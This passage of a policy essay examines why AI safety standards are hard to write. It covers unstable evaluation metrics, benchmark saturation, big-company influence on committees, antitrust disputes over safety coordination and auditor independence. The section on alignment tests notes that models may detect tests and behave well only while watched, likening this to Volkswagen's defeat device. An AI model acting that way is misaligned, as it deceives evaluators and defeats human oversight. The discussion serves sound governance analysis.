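where $B$ is the bandwidth in hertz and $S/N$ is the ratio of signal power to noise power. With a bandwidth of 100 megahertz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise, the limit is about 997 megabits per second for one pair of antennas. If a company claimed 1,500, a university lecturer could tell that something was wrong without ever seeing the company's equipment.

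Conformance tests then check finished products. A laboratory connects a phone to equipment that imitates a network and measures whether the phone sends the right signals at the right power. A phone that passes will usually work on a real network, and customers complain quickly if it does not. The technology being tested is also stable, because 3GPP freezes each release and the physics of radio waves does not change.

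Engineers could agree on whether one code corrected more errors than another, even though demand for 5G and its performance in everyday use were still uncertain. Nobody could be sure which new services customers would pay for, and a peak speed in ideal conditions is a poor predictor of the speed on a crowded train.

Etienne Chaponniere, Qualcomm's vice-president for technical standards, told a panel in February 2026 that a telecommunications company can't ship a product until it complies with the standard, whereas AI safety standards typically come after the products, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* (2026). AI committees can therefore examine real products, but they lack much of the measurement science that 5G engineers had before their products existed.

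### Disagreement about what to measure

Candidates for a common measure of AI capability include perplexity, scores on hard questions and the length of task a model can finish. These can rank models differently, and none of them directly measures harm. For safety, someone also has to decide where to set the pass mark. Rebecca Weiss, who runs the benchmark consortium MLCommons, told the same panel that people keep having to ask what is "good enough", according to Digital Watch's summary. Different industries may reasonably give different answers.

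Some disagreement is healthy at this stage. Mueller and Yoo argue that voluntary standards allow parallel experiments, which can show which practices work best. But a regulator that has to decide about a model next month can't wait for the results.

### One model, several scores

METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes 50% of the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In June 2026 its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on the method, and METR did not consider them robust. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference equal to about 18 months of progress if time horizons double every four months.

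If a standard required stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be well below the limit by one method and far above it by the other two. METR deserves credit for showing how uncertain the result was, and it had already warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A developer that had to report only one number could have chosen the most convenient one.

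In September, the ARC Prize foundation got an equally awkward result when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the day the model launched. The foundation's benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of interactive puzzles that people can solve. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used features OpenAI designed to manage the information a model keeps available during a long task.

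The standard harness gives every model similar tools, so ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing companies. But someone who wants to misuse a model will use the best tools they can get, so the higher figure might be more relevant to a test of dangerous capabilities. A standard would have to specify the harness for each purpose, and a committee could change the ranking of models by choosing a different harness, even if the questions stayed the same.

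Running a test more often reduces measurement error, but it won't settle which tools the model should have. People have to decide that, and developers usually know best which choice would help their own models.

### Tests that expire before a standard is ready

A formal standard usually takes 18 to 36 months from proposal to publication, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, which cites a paper by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Some benchmarks become saturated sooner than that. Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest group of problems in its FrontierMath benchmark, in July 2025, when the best score was about 5%. According to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, 14 months later, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

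The two scores are not perfectly comparable. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of all its problems and left Tier 4 with 43 problems instead of 50. But even if errors had made 42% of the original Tier 4 problems unsolvable, a score of 5% would have meant solving only about 9% of the others, so the corrections can't explain much of the rise.

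If a committee had chosen Tier 4 for a standard on the day the test launched, the standard would have been published between January 2027 and July 2028. By then, the test would have been unable to distinguish the best models for four to 22 months. The first harmonised standard for the EU's AI Act took longer still, more than 36 months from request to citation.

FrontierMath is an extreme case, and some tests remain useful after a model gets a perfect score. For example, everyone should hope that models score 100% on a test of whether they refuse to help with a weapon, and the test is still useful as long as it can catch a later model that fails. But developers can train their models on such a test once it is published, so its questions may need replacing just as often.

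The AI systems being tested also change. Developers replace models within months, and customers connect them to new tools or let several of them work together. AI evaluation has no close equivalent to the frozen release that keeps a phone test meaningful for years. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that moving from a model to a whole system and then to several agents adds more sources of variation. She doubts that people have worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively.

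### When passing says little about behaviour

For AI safety, the link between passing a test and the desired outcome is probably the weakest of the four parts. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from test results beyond the specific settings tested.

The difficulty is greatest for alignment tests, which check whether a model follows the intentions of its developers and users. A model that detects it is being tested can behave well until the test ends. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote in an open statement that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in contexts where they believe nobody is watching or controlling them.

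Volkswagen's diesel cars offer a rough comparison. Their software detected the laboratory emissions test and made the engines run more cleanly during it, which researchers helped uncover by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. Engineers had written the software to do this, and investigators could look for it. But an AI model may learn to detect tests without anyone intending it, and evaluators can't easily observe millions of private conversations to see how it behaves elsewhere.

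Existing tests still have some value. Mallen also thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks to pursue a very long-term goal. Conrad Stosz of the AI Evaluator Forum considers evaluation results among the industry's best evidence about safety. But results can be useful evidence to an expert who knows how a test was done and still not give regulators a pass mark they can apply without further judgement.

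### How unsettled science favours developers

Shannon's formula is in textbooks, so a small company or a university can use it to challenge Ericsson. Someone who wants to challenge an AI developer's evaluation may need the model itself, details of its training and the techniques that bring out its best performance. The developer has all of these and publishes only some. Even a committee with excellent voting rules would still depend on the developer to explain what the evaluation's results mean.

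Pressure from regulators increases this advantage. Joslyn Barnhart of Google DeepMind told the February panel that regulation already refers to standards that don't exist yet. Her company had not invested heavily in standards before, but it now considers them a top priority. When public research is incomplete and a committee needs text quickly, it will probably start with what a large company has already written for internal use.

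Microsoft, for instance, has a Responsible AI Standard that applies to its product, engineering and sales teams. Amanda Craig, who leads the company's public policy work on AI, told the panel that it wants to work with other companies and governments to define "what good looks like". Microsoft's experience could save a committee a lot of time, but it could also lead to requirements that suit a company with a large compliance department and are awkward for a company of ten.

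NIST considers process-oriented frameworks especially important when there are no good metrics for performance. This is sensible, since requiring a company to look for risks is better than requiring nothing. But it also means that standards tend to focus on processes while the science is immature, and large companies already have processes to offer.

An early standard can fix one company's method in place. For example, if a standard required every evaluator to use a harness built around OpenAI's way of managing information, other developers would have to rebuild their software to suit it or accept lower scores. If someone later invented a better harness, its scores would not be comparable with the old ones, which would be a good reason to keep the old harness.

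NIST warns that a standard that gets ahead of the science may be "unhelpful, counterproductive, or even technically incoherent". Mueller and Yoo, who favour private standards, acknowledge that detailed specifications give developers clearer guidance but become obsolete sooner.

Waiting for the science to settle also has risks. According to ITU, few companies have adopted formal AI standards, and there is a patchwork of unofficial industry frameworks that are developed faster. A company can therefore choose whichever suits it best. If committees wait, developers will set the norms anyway, with fewer rules about who can take part.

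### Why short-lived tests only partly limit influence

A company that gets its patented method into a mobile standard can collect royalties for many years, whereas one that controlled the leading mathematics test from July 2025 would have had about 14 months to benefit from it. When tests are replaced this quickly, competitors soon get another chance, and controlling any single test is less rewarding.

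Suppose a company has a 40% chance of getting its method adopted each time a committee chooses a test. If the committee chooses once for seven years, the company has a 40% chance of controlling the test for the whole period. If the committee chooses every 14 months instead, it makes six choices, and the company has only a 0.4% chance of winning them all. In both cases, the company controls the test 40% of the time on average.

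Winning one round may also help a company win the next, because it then has experienced staff and knows the weaknesses of the old test. If a win raises the company's chance in the next round to 70%, and a loss returns it to 40%, the company will control the test about 57% of the time in the long run. Frequent replacement would then prevent permanent control, but the company would still have more influence than its initial chance suggests.

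Frequent revisions also require more attendance. ITU reports that many small firms, civil society groups and delegations from poorer countries lack the money and time to take part, while staff of big technology companies attend for up to 80 hours a week (presumably their combined time). A committee that reopened its tests every quarter would widen this gap.

People may keep using the same definitions, reporting forms and capability thresholds after the original test questions have been retired. Outsiders with limited time should probably concentrate on these, and worry less about who wrote a benchmark that will be saturated next year.

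### What NIST considers ready

NIST's plan sorts topics for AI standards into three groups using four criteria: a widely recognised need, the benefit of involving other countries, the benefit of finishing soon, and enough existing scientific work. NIST applied these criteria qualitatively in July 2024. The April 2025 version (Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts, 2025) made only minor editorial changes, so the assessment predates many of the models and tests to which people now apply it.

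| NIST's group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Urgently needed and ready | Terminology, measurement methods, risk management, security and privacy, incident response plans |
| Needed, but requiring more scientific work or maturity | Energy use of AI models, procedures for checking compliance, test datasets |
| Needed, but requiring significant foundational work | Explaining a model's decisions, arranging how people and AI work together, comparing AI hardware |

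The first group is less mature than it sounds, because NIST put a topic there if at least one part of it was ready. Within measurement methods, one of those topics, it judged that general practices and tests for bias had a good foundation. But it wanted more work on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, on measuring whether safeguards work, and on how to test for some safety risks. The tests that matter most for frontier AI are therefore mostly unfinished, even though NIST classed the topic as ready.

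NIST also thinks people should agree on what to test and how before settling on standard datasets. AI developers often do the reverse, and a popular benchmark gradually becomes the definition of an ability. This has produced useful tests, but it lets whoever writes the questions decide what counts as the ability, which a committee would normally discuss first.

Ho and O'Sullivan note that formal standards bodies use documents less final than a full standard, such as technical specifications, for topics that are still developing or lack enough consensus. These seem well suited to AI tests, especially if legislators do not treat them as finished standards.

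Another option is to separate the lasting requirements from the tests. According to Digital Watch's summary, Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, told the February panel that process standards should remain usable as models improve, while evaluators update the specific tests. For example, a standard could require developers to test for cyberattack skills before release and refer them to a separate list of current tests. This would solve much of the timing problem, but whoever maintained the list would have a lot of influence.

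Lee Wan Sie, who works on AI governance for Singapore's government, hoped to get testing methods through ISO within a year, which would be considerably faster than usual. That might be realistic for instructions on how to design and document a test, but much less so for a list of dangerous capabilities with a pass mark for each.

### What can transfer to AI

The telecommunications approach is to agree on detailed text, freeze it for a time and check products against it. Some AI subjects are ready for this because they don't depend on a reliable measure of danger. One example is a common form for reporting tests, which would require evaluators to state the harness, the number of attempts and their access to the model. Developers could use the form without agreeing on the best benchmark, and readers would see why Astra had two such different scores.

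Ordinary security controls, such as restricting who can copy a model, can be based on established cybersecurity practice, but defences against attacks on the model itself are less mature. Committees could already standardise the procedure for capability thresholds, including who decides that a model has crossed one and what must happen next. They would struggle to justify a universal numerical threshold while METR's figures for one model differ by a factor of 24.

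The ratings below are judgements based on the four parts of settledness and, where it covers the subject, NIST's plan.

| Subject | Does the approach transfer? | What a committee could write | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Now | Definitions of systems, models and types of test | Agreed meanings for newer terms, such as red-teaming |
| Incident reports | Now | A common form, deadlines and a contact point | Agreement on which events count and how serious they are |
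| Security controls | In part | Rules on access, logging and protecting stored models | Proven defences against attacks specific to AI |
| Test reporting | Now | A list of what evaluators must disclose about method and access | Scores that remain comparable across harnesses |
| Capability thresholds | In part | A procedure for setting thresholds and acting on them | A repeatable measure with a known link to real danger |
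| Alignment tests | Not yet | Guidance on designing and documenting experiments | A way to test models that recognise tests, and evidence that passing predicts behaviour in use |

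## Rules that limit dominant contributors

If a committee wrote a common form for reporting AI incidents today, a few developers might supply most of the text. Standards bodies, courts and legislators have tried several ways to limit this kind of influence. Each tends to restrict one means of influence and leave others available. For example, a company that loses its extra votes may pay consultants to make its case instead.

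### Balance between interest groups

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits US standards bodies, has committees sort their members into interest categories such as producers, users and people with a general interest. Its traditional test is that no category should hold a majority of a committee's seats, or more than a third if the committee works on safety standards.

Limiting a group to a third of a committee's members can still leave it with a veto if the committee needs a supermajority to adopt a text. Suppose ten of 30 members are AI developers and a text needs 75% of the votes, or at least 23. If all ten developers oppose a strict test, it gets at most 20 votes and fails. Under a simple majority, the other 20 members could adopt it.

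Supermajority requirements do more damage to safety standards than to compatibility standards, because a developer that dislikes a safety test may be happy with no standard. The committee could make blocking less attractive by agreeing in advance that a public body's draft will apply if the committee misses a deadline.

Companies can also get around the categories. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, an unsigned newsletter article, reports that Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI. If a committee counted OpenAI as a producer and Microsoft as a user, companies that profit from the same models would be represented in both categories. The limit also has to apply wherever the real decision takes place. Allied Tube avoided the fire association's one-third limit by recruiting voters for the annual meeting, which had no such limit.

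### One vote per company

In June 2006 the engineering association IEEE suspended its 802.20 working group on mobile broadband for almost four months after a preliminary investigation found a lack of transparency and possible dominance. Votes belonged to individual engineers, so a company could gain votes by sending more employees or paying consultants to attend. In July 2007 the group switched to one vote per organisation, and IEEE approved its standard in June 2008.

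The group still finished its standard under the new voting rule. But it had already been working for years when it changed its rules, so the case is weak evidence of what it would have written under fairer rules from the start. The standard never had much of a market, and the group was inactive by 2011.

A limit on votes works only if the committee knows who pays each participant. The World Wide Web Consortium gives related members a single vote between them and requires participants to disclose relationships that others could reasonably see as a conflict of interest. JTC 21, the European AI committee, could adopt a similar disclosure rule without excluding anyone. The rule would have to cover clients and research funders as well as employers, because otherwise consultants and academics with industry money would still look independent.

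Disclosure would let other members see when four apparently separate supporters of a clause have the same client, though it wouldn't take away anyone's vote.

### The cost of contested committees

More participants with more at stake can make a committee slower. The economist Timothy Simcoe studied this in *Standard Setting Committees* (2012) with data from the Internet Engineering Task Force. Between 1993 and 2003, as the internet changed from a research network to a commercial one, the task force took longer and longer to agree on standards.

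In Simcoe's model, each participant can accept the current proposal or hold out for one that suits it better. Holding out becomes more attractive as the commercial stakes rise. To test this, he measured conflict by the share of commercial participants in each working group. He also compared standards with documents the task force publishes only for information, which companies have less reason to fight over. Commercial participation was associated with longer delays for standards in particular, so harder technical problems are unlikely to explain the whole slowdown.

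This is good evidence that commercial conflict causes delays, but consumer groups or universities would not necessarily cause the same delay, because the newcomers in Simcoe's data were mostly companies with products to defend. Speed is also not the only consideration. The dispute at JTC 21 over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed work by more than a year, but it kept out a standard that the Commission considered unsuitable.

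AI tests can become outdated quickly, so committees could limit long debates to definitions and thresholds and let a smaller group replace the test questions under published criteria.

### When competitors may lawfully write a standard

Competitors who agree on a standard also restrict what they sell, so competition law could in principle forbid such agreements. According to The Monopoly Problem, the US Supreme Court approved standard-setting by market participants in 1925, in a case about maple flooring, but was extremely suspicious of private safety standards in the 1960s. Courts now judge genuine standards under the "rule of reason", by looking at their actual effect on competition.

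Hovenkamp explains that under this rule, a challenger has to prove that the standards body has market power and that the standard actually limits competition on price or quality. A body that covers a whole industry usually has that power, so most disputes are about its conduct. Courts tend to defer to the experts if the process was reasonable. Two facts counted in the standard's favour in the refrigerator case. Manufacturers could read objective requirements before selling a product, and states could use the criteria in their own rules.

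An AI standards body should therefore publish its methods and pass marks. It could still keep the questions secret.

Hovenkamp thinks members of such a body may agree not to deploy a product it has identified as unsafe. But he thinks a "naked" agreement to restrain innovation, without a proper standard-setting process, is unlikely to work. Competitors would choose the amount of innovation that earns them the most, which he expects to be much less than the best amount for society.

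Under a US law from 2004, a standards body that notifies the authorities of its work owes a successful antitrust plaintiff only the actual losses instead of three times as much. To qualify, the body needs open procedures, a balance of interests, an appeals process and decisions by consensus. The law doesn't extend this protection to the companies that take part. As the press has described it, the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI might not qualify, so its founders have a practical reason to let others in.

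### The dispute over an exemption

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for leading developers to coordinate a slowdown in development. He wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* in The Indian Express. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety, and said OpenAI had already been discussing it with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

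The idea already had bipartisan support in Congress. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill at one stage of that year's negotiations. The effort involved Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), argued that companies were asking for barriers that would protect them from new competitors. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he told an audience in Washington, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. He was giving his personal opinion, but the FTC and the Justice Department share responsibility for enforcing competition law.

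Others thought an exemption was unnecessary. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes leave companies more room to coordinate than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, and propose a structure for safety talks that could be used until Washington provides better leadership.

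Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, considers many of the companies' safety worries genuine, but he warned against letting them form a "safety cartel" in the Tom's Hardware article *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. The article also cites a Mozilla estimate that open-weight models are just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. If that is right, a coordinated slowdown would be risky for closed developers unless it also covered their open-weight competitors, so closed developers have a commercial reason to want broad rules.

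The scope of the request is also unclear. Amodei made a narrow request, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies approaching Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. In mid-September, the Justice Department's antitrust chief, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, but none had asked for a meeting by then, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

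### Test methods, release dates and pace

"Safety coordination" covers agreements with very different effects on competition. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter joint testing and information sharing even when they are clearly beneficial. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) deals with a coordinated pause, which antitrust law might well prevent. The ratings in the table are judgements based on these sources, not legal rulings.

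| What competitors agree on | Likely antitrust risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing details of an attack or a weakness | Low | Official guidance already accepts similar sharing in cybersecurity |
| A common test method | Usually low | Each company still decides what to release and when |
| A pass mark that members must meet | Depends on the process and the mark | It can keep a rival's model off the market |
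| Release dates or a slower pace | High | It directly limits what customers can buy |

Safety thresholds are a hard case for these rules because, as AI Central points out, a company that helps to set a threshold can influence when a competitor's model clears it. For example, if three developers of closed models agreed that nobody should release a model that can't be withdrawn later, the rule would exclude every open-weight competitor. Setting the threshold through a public body would make the safety argument for it easier to believe.

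In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The Trump administration has considered updating this guidance for AI. According to Mondaq, the guidance would suit the sharing of attack patterns and defences, but wouldn't necessarily cover agreements about capabilities or release timing. In December 2024 the Biden administration withdrew broader guidelines from 2000 on how competitors may collaborate. The agencies have since asked whether to replace them, according to a comment from the Mercatus Center.

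Lawfare published a proposal for renewed guidance or a safe harbour in law, a list of activities that companies can carry out without antitrust risk. Guidance is quicker to issue, but it binds only the agencies that issue it, so states and private plaintiffs can still sue.

On 18 September, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs accept each company's right to slow down on its own. They object to an agreement that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce", because it would make subscriptions less valuable.

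The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement. Much of the coordination they allege consists of public statements the other companies' leaders made on a single day endorsing Amodei's essay. Competitors may reach the same view without agreeing to act on it, and US courts generally require evidence of more than parallel behaviour. But even a weak case can worry a company's lawyers. If ten million subscribers each lost two dollars a month for a year, the damages would be $240 million, or $720 million after trebling.

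If developers do need to agree on the pace of development, the Defense Production Act may offer a safer way than private talks. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they act under a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors and supervises. Officials used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. No one has tested whether it could cover AI development, but officials would at least attend the meetings and could stop the companies from discussing prices.

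### Paying for seats and writing the first draft

Competition law can punish a company for packing a meeting with its supporters, but it doesn't provide representatives for the public. In the participation model, people who each have a small stake won't pay for an expert. The EU's grants to consumer groups, trade unions and small firms partly solve this, though these organisations still have no vote.

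Such funding is cheap by the industry's standards. Ten full-time specialists at $300,000 each would cost $3 million a year, or 0.06% of the revenue of a company with annual sales of $5 billion. The money should come from a compulsory levy or taxes, because developers who could choose whom to support would probably prefer groups that agree with them.

California's utility regulator orders utilities to compensate consumer and other groups that make a "substantial contribution" to its decisions. This rewards useful work instead of attendance, but a group has to cover its own costs until the regulator rules on its claim. A fund for AI standards could pay part of those costs in advance.

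Public bodies can also write the first draft of a standard. In 2025 NIST began a "zero drafts" project, in which its staff collect comments, write a preliminary text and pass it to a private standards body. The early topics include how to document datasets and models and how to test AI systems. A small firm can send NIST a written comment without joining a committee or travelling to its meetings.

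Large companies can still send NIST the most comments, and the standards body can change the draft afterwards. It is too early to know how much of NIST's wording will remain in the final standard. But researchers can compare the final standard with the public first draft. If a requirement has been removed, they can find out who proposed removing it, provided the standards body keeps and publishes the record.

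### Test sets that a public body owns

NIST's tests of face recognition show that a public body with its own test data can publish findings that few vendors would have volunteered. For a 2019 report, NIST ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs from government collections. Many produced more false matches for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, often 10 to 100 times as many.

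Developers sent NIST their software, so they never saw the test photographs. Frontier developers usually keep a model on their own servers, so an evaluator has to send the questions there. A developer could then record the questions and train its next model on the answers. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) describes a deal that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating to test each other's commercial models, in which each would guarantee not to retain the other's data. A public evaluator could demand the same guarantee, though it would struggle to verify compliance without inspecting the company's systems.

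Rivals know the technology well and have a reason to look for faults, so mutual testing could find problems that a poorly funded agency would miss. But two companies that test each other repeatedly have a reason to keep quiet about what they find, since each can retaliate against an embarrassing disclosure. The proposed deal would also leave out internal models, such as the one behind the Hugging Face break-in.

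A public test set is of little use if the developer won't provide the model. In September 2026, Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing before release. According to Fladgate, this was a first for a major model.

### Who writes the criteria for auditors

US state laws are starting to replace voluntary promises with legal duties. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. The framework must explain how the company uses national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". Advice from the Frontier Model Forum could therefore matter under the law without going through a standards committee. As passed, SB 53 did not require an outside audit.

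*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report with many contributors from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes this as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to detailed rules. Companies design their own safety practices because they have much of the expertise, and public bodies check their claims. New York has adopted a similar framework, as has Illinois with SB 315. According to the report, California needs more capacity for evaluation and assessment. The report discloses that two people who worked on it have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered faster progress on independent oversight and gave an expert group two months to recommend stronger laws.

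If an auditor only has to check that a developer followed its own framework, the developer can pass with a useless test. For example, the framework might promise a test of the model's cyberattack skills before each release, and the auditor would only confirm that the developer ran it. To judge whether the framework is good enough, the auditor needs a criterion from outside it.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the federal FRONTIER Act in July 2026. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion piece in the newsletter Amuse on X, explains that the bill would require large developers to undergo an annual audit against their own framework. Companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed organisation to judge whether the framework kept catastrophic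 risk acceptably low. Because the heaviest burden would fall on incumbents, the bill is hard to describe as an attempt to shield them from competition.

The newsletter's greater concern is a shortage of assessors, because a developer could wait months for an appointment if only a few organisations qualify. The bill addresses this risk by requiring an annual official review of the assessor market, including its independence and barriers to entry.

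A new under secretary of commerce would license the assessors, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). But a licence shows only that an assessor is qualified, and assessors would still need shared criteria for what counts as adequate. Like Australia's planned regulator, they might use the methods of the Standards Authority for Frontier AI if no others existed. An auditor seeking the authority's accreditation might also hesitate to apply stricter criteria than the authority's founders wanted. The Commerce Department could avoid this by publishing its own criteria for comment and explaining which suggestions it accepted.

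Federal law could also weaken state rules. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill as introduced would move the frontier safety rules of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), by 1 December Trahan was reworking the bill to override only weaker state laws and to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Letting states set stricter rules than Congress would be a useful safeguard if developers succeed in weakening the federal criteria.

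Good criteria won't help if auditors depend on the companies they judge. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck part of their work. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and their assigned factories then reduced their pollution.

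AI regulators could copy the random assignment and central payment almost directly if there are enough qualified auditors. But the Gujarat auditors only had to measure smoke against a limit the regulator had already set. For AI, the arrangement would work best at first for facts an auditor can establish, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised and reported all the results.
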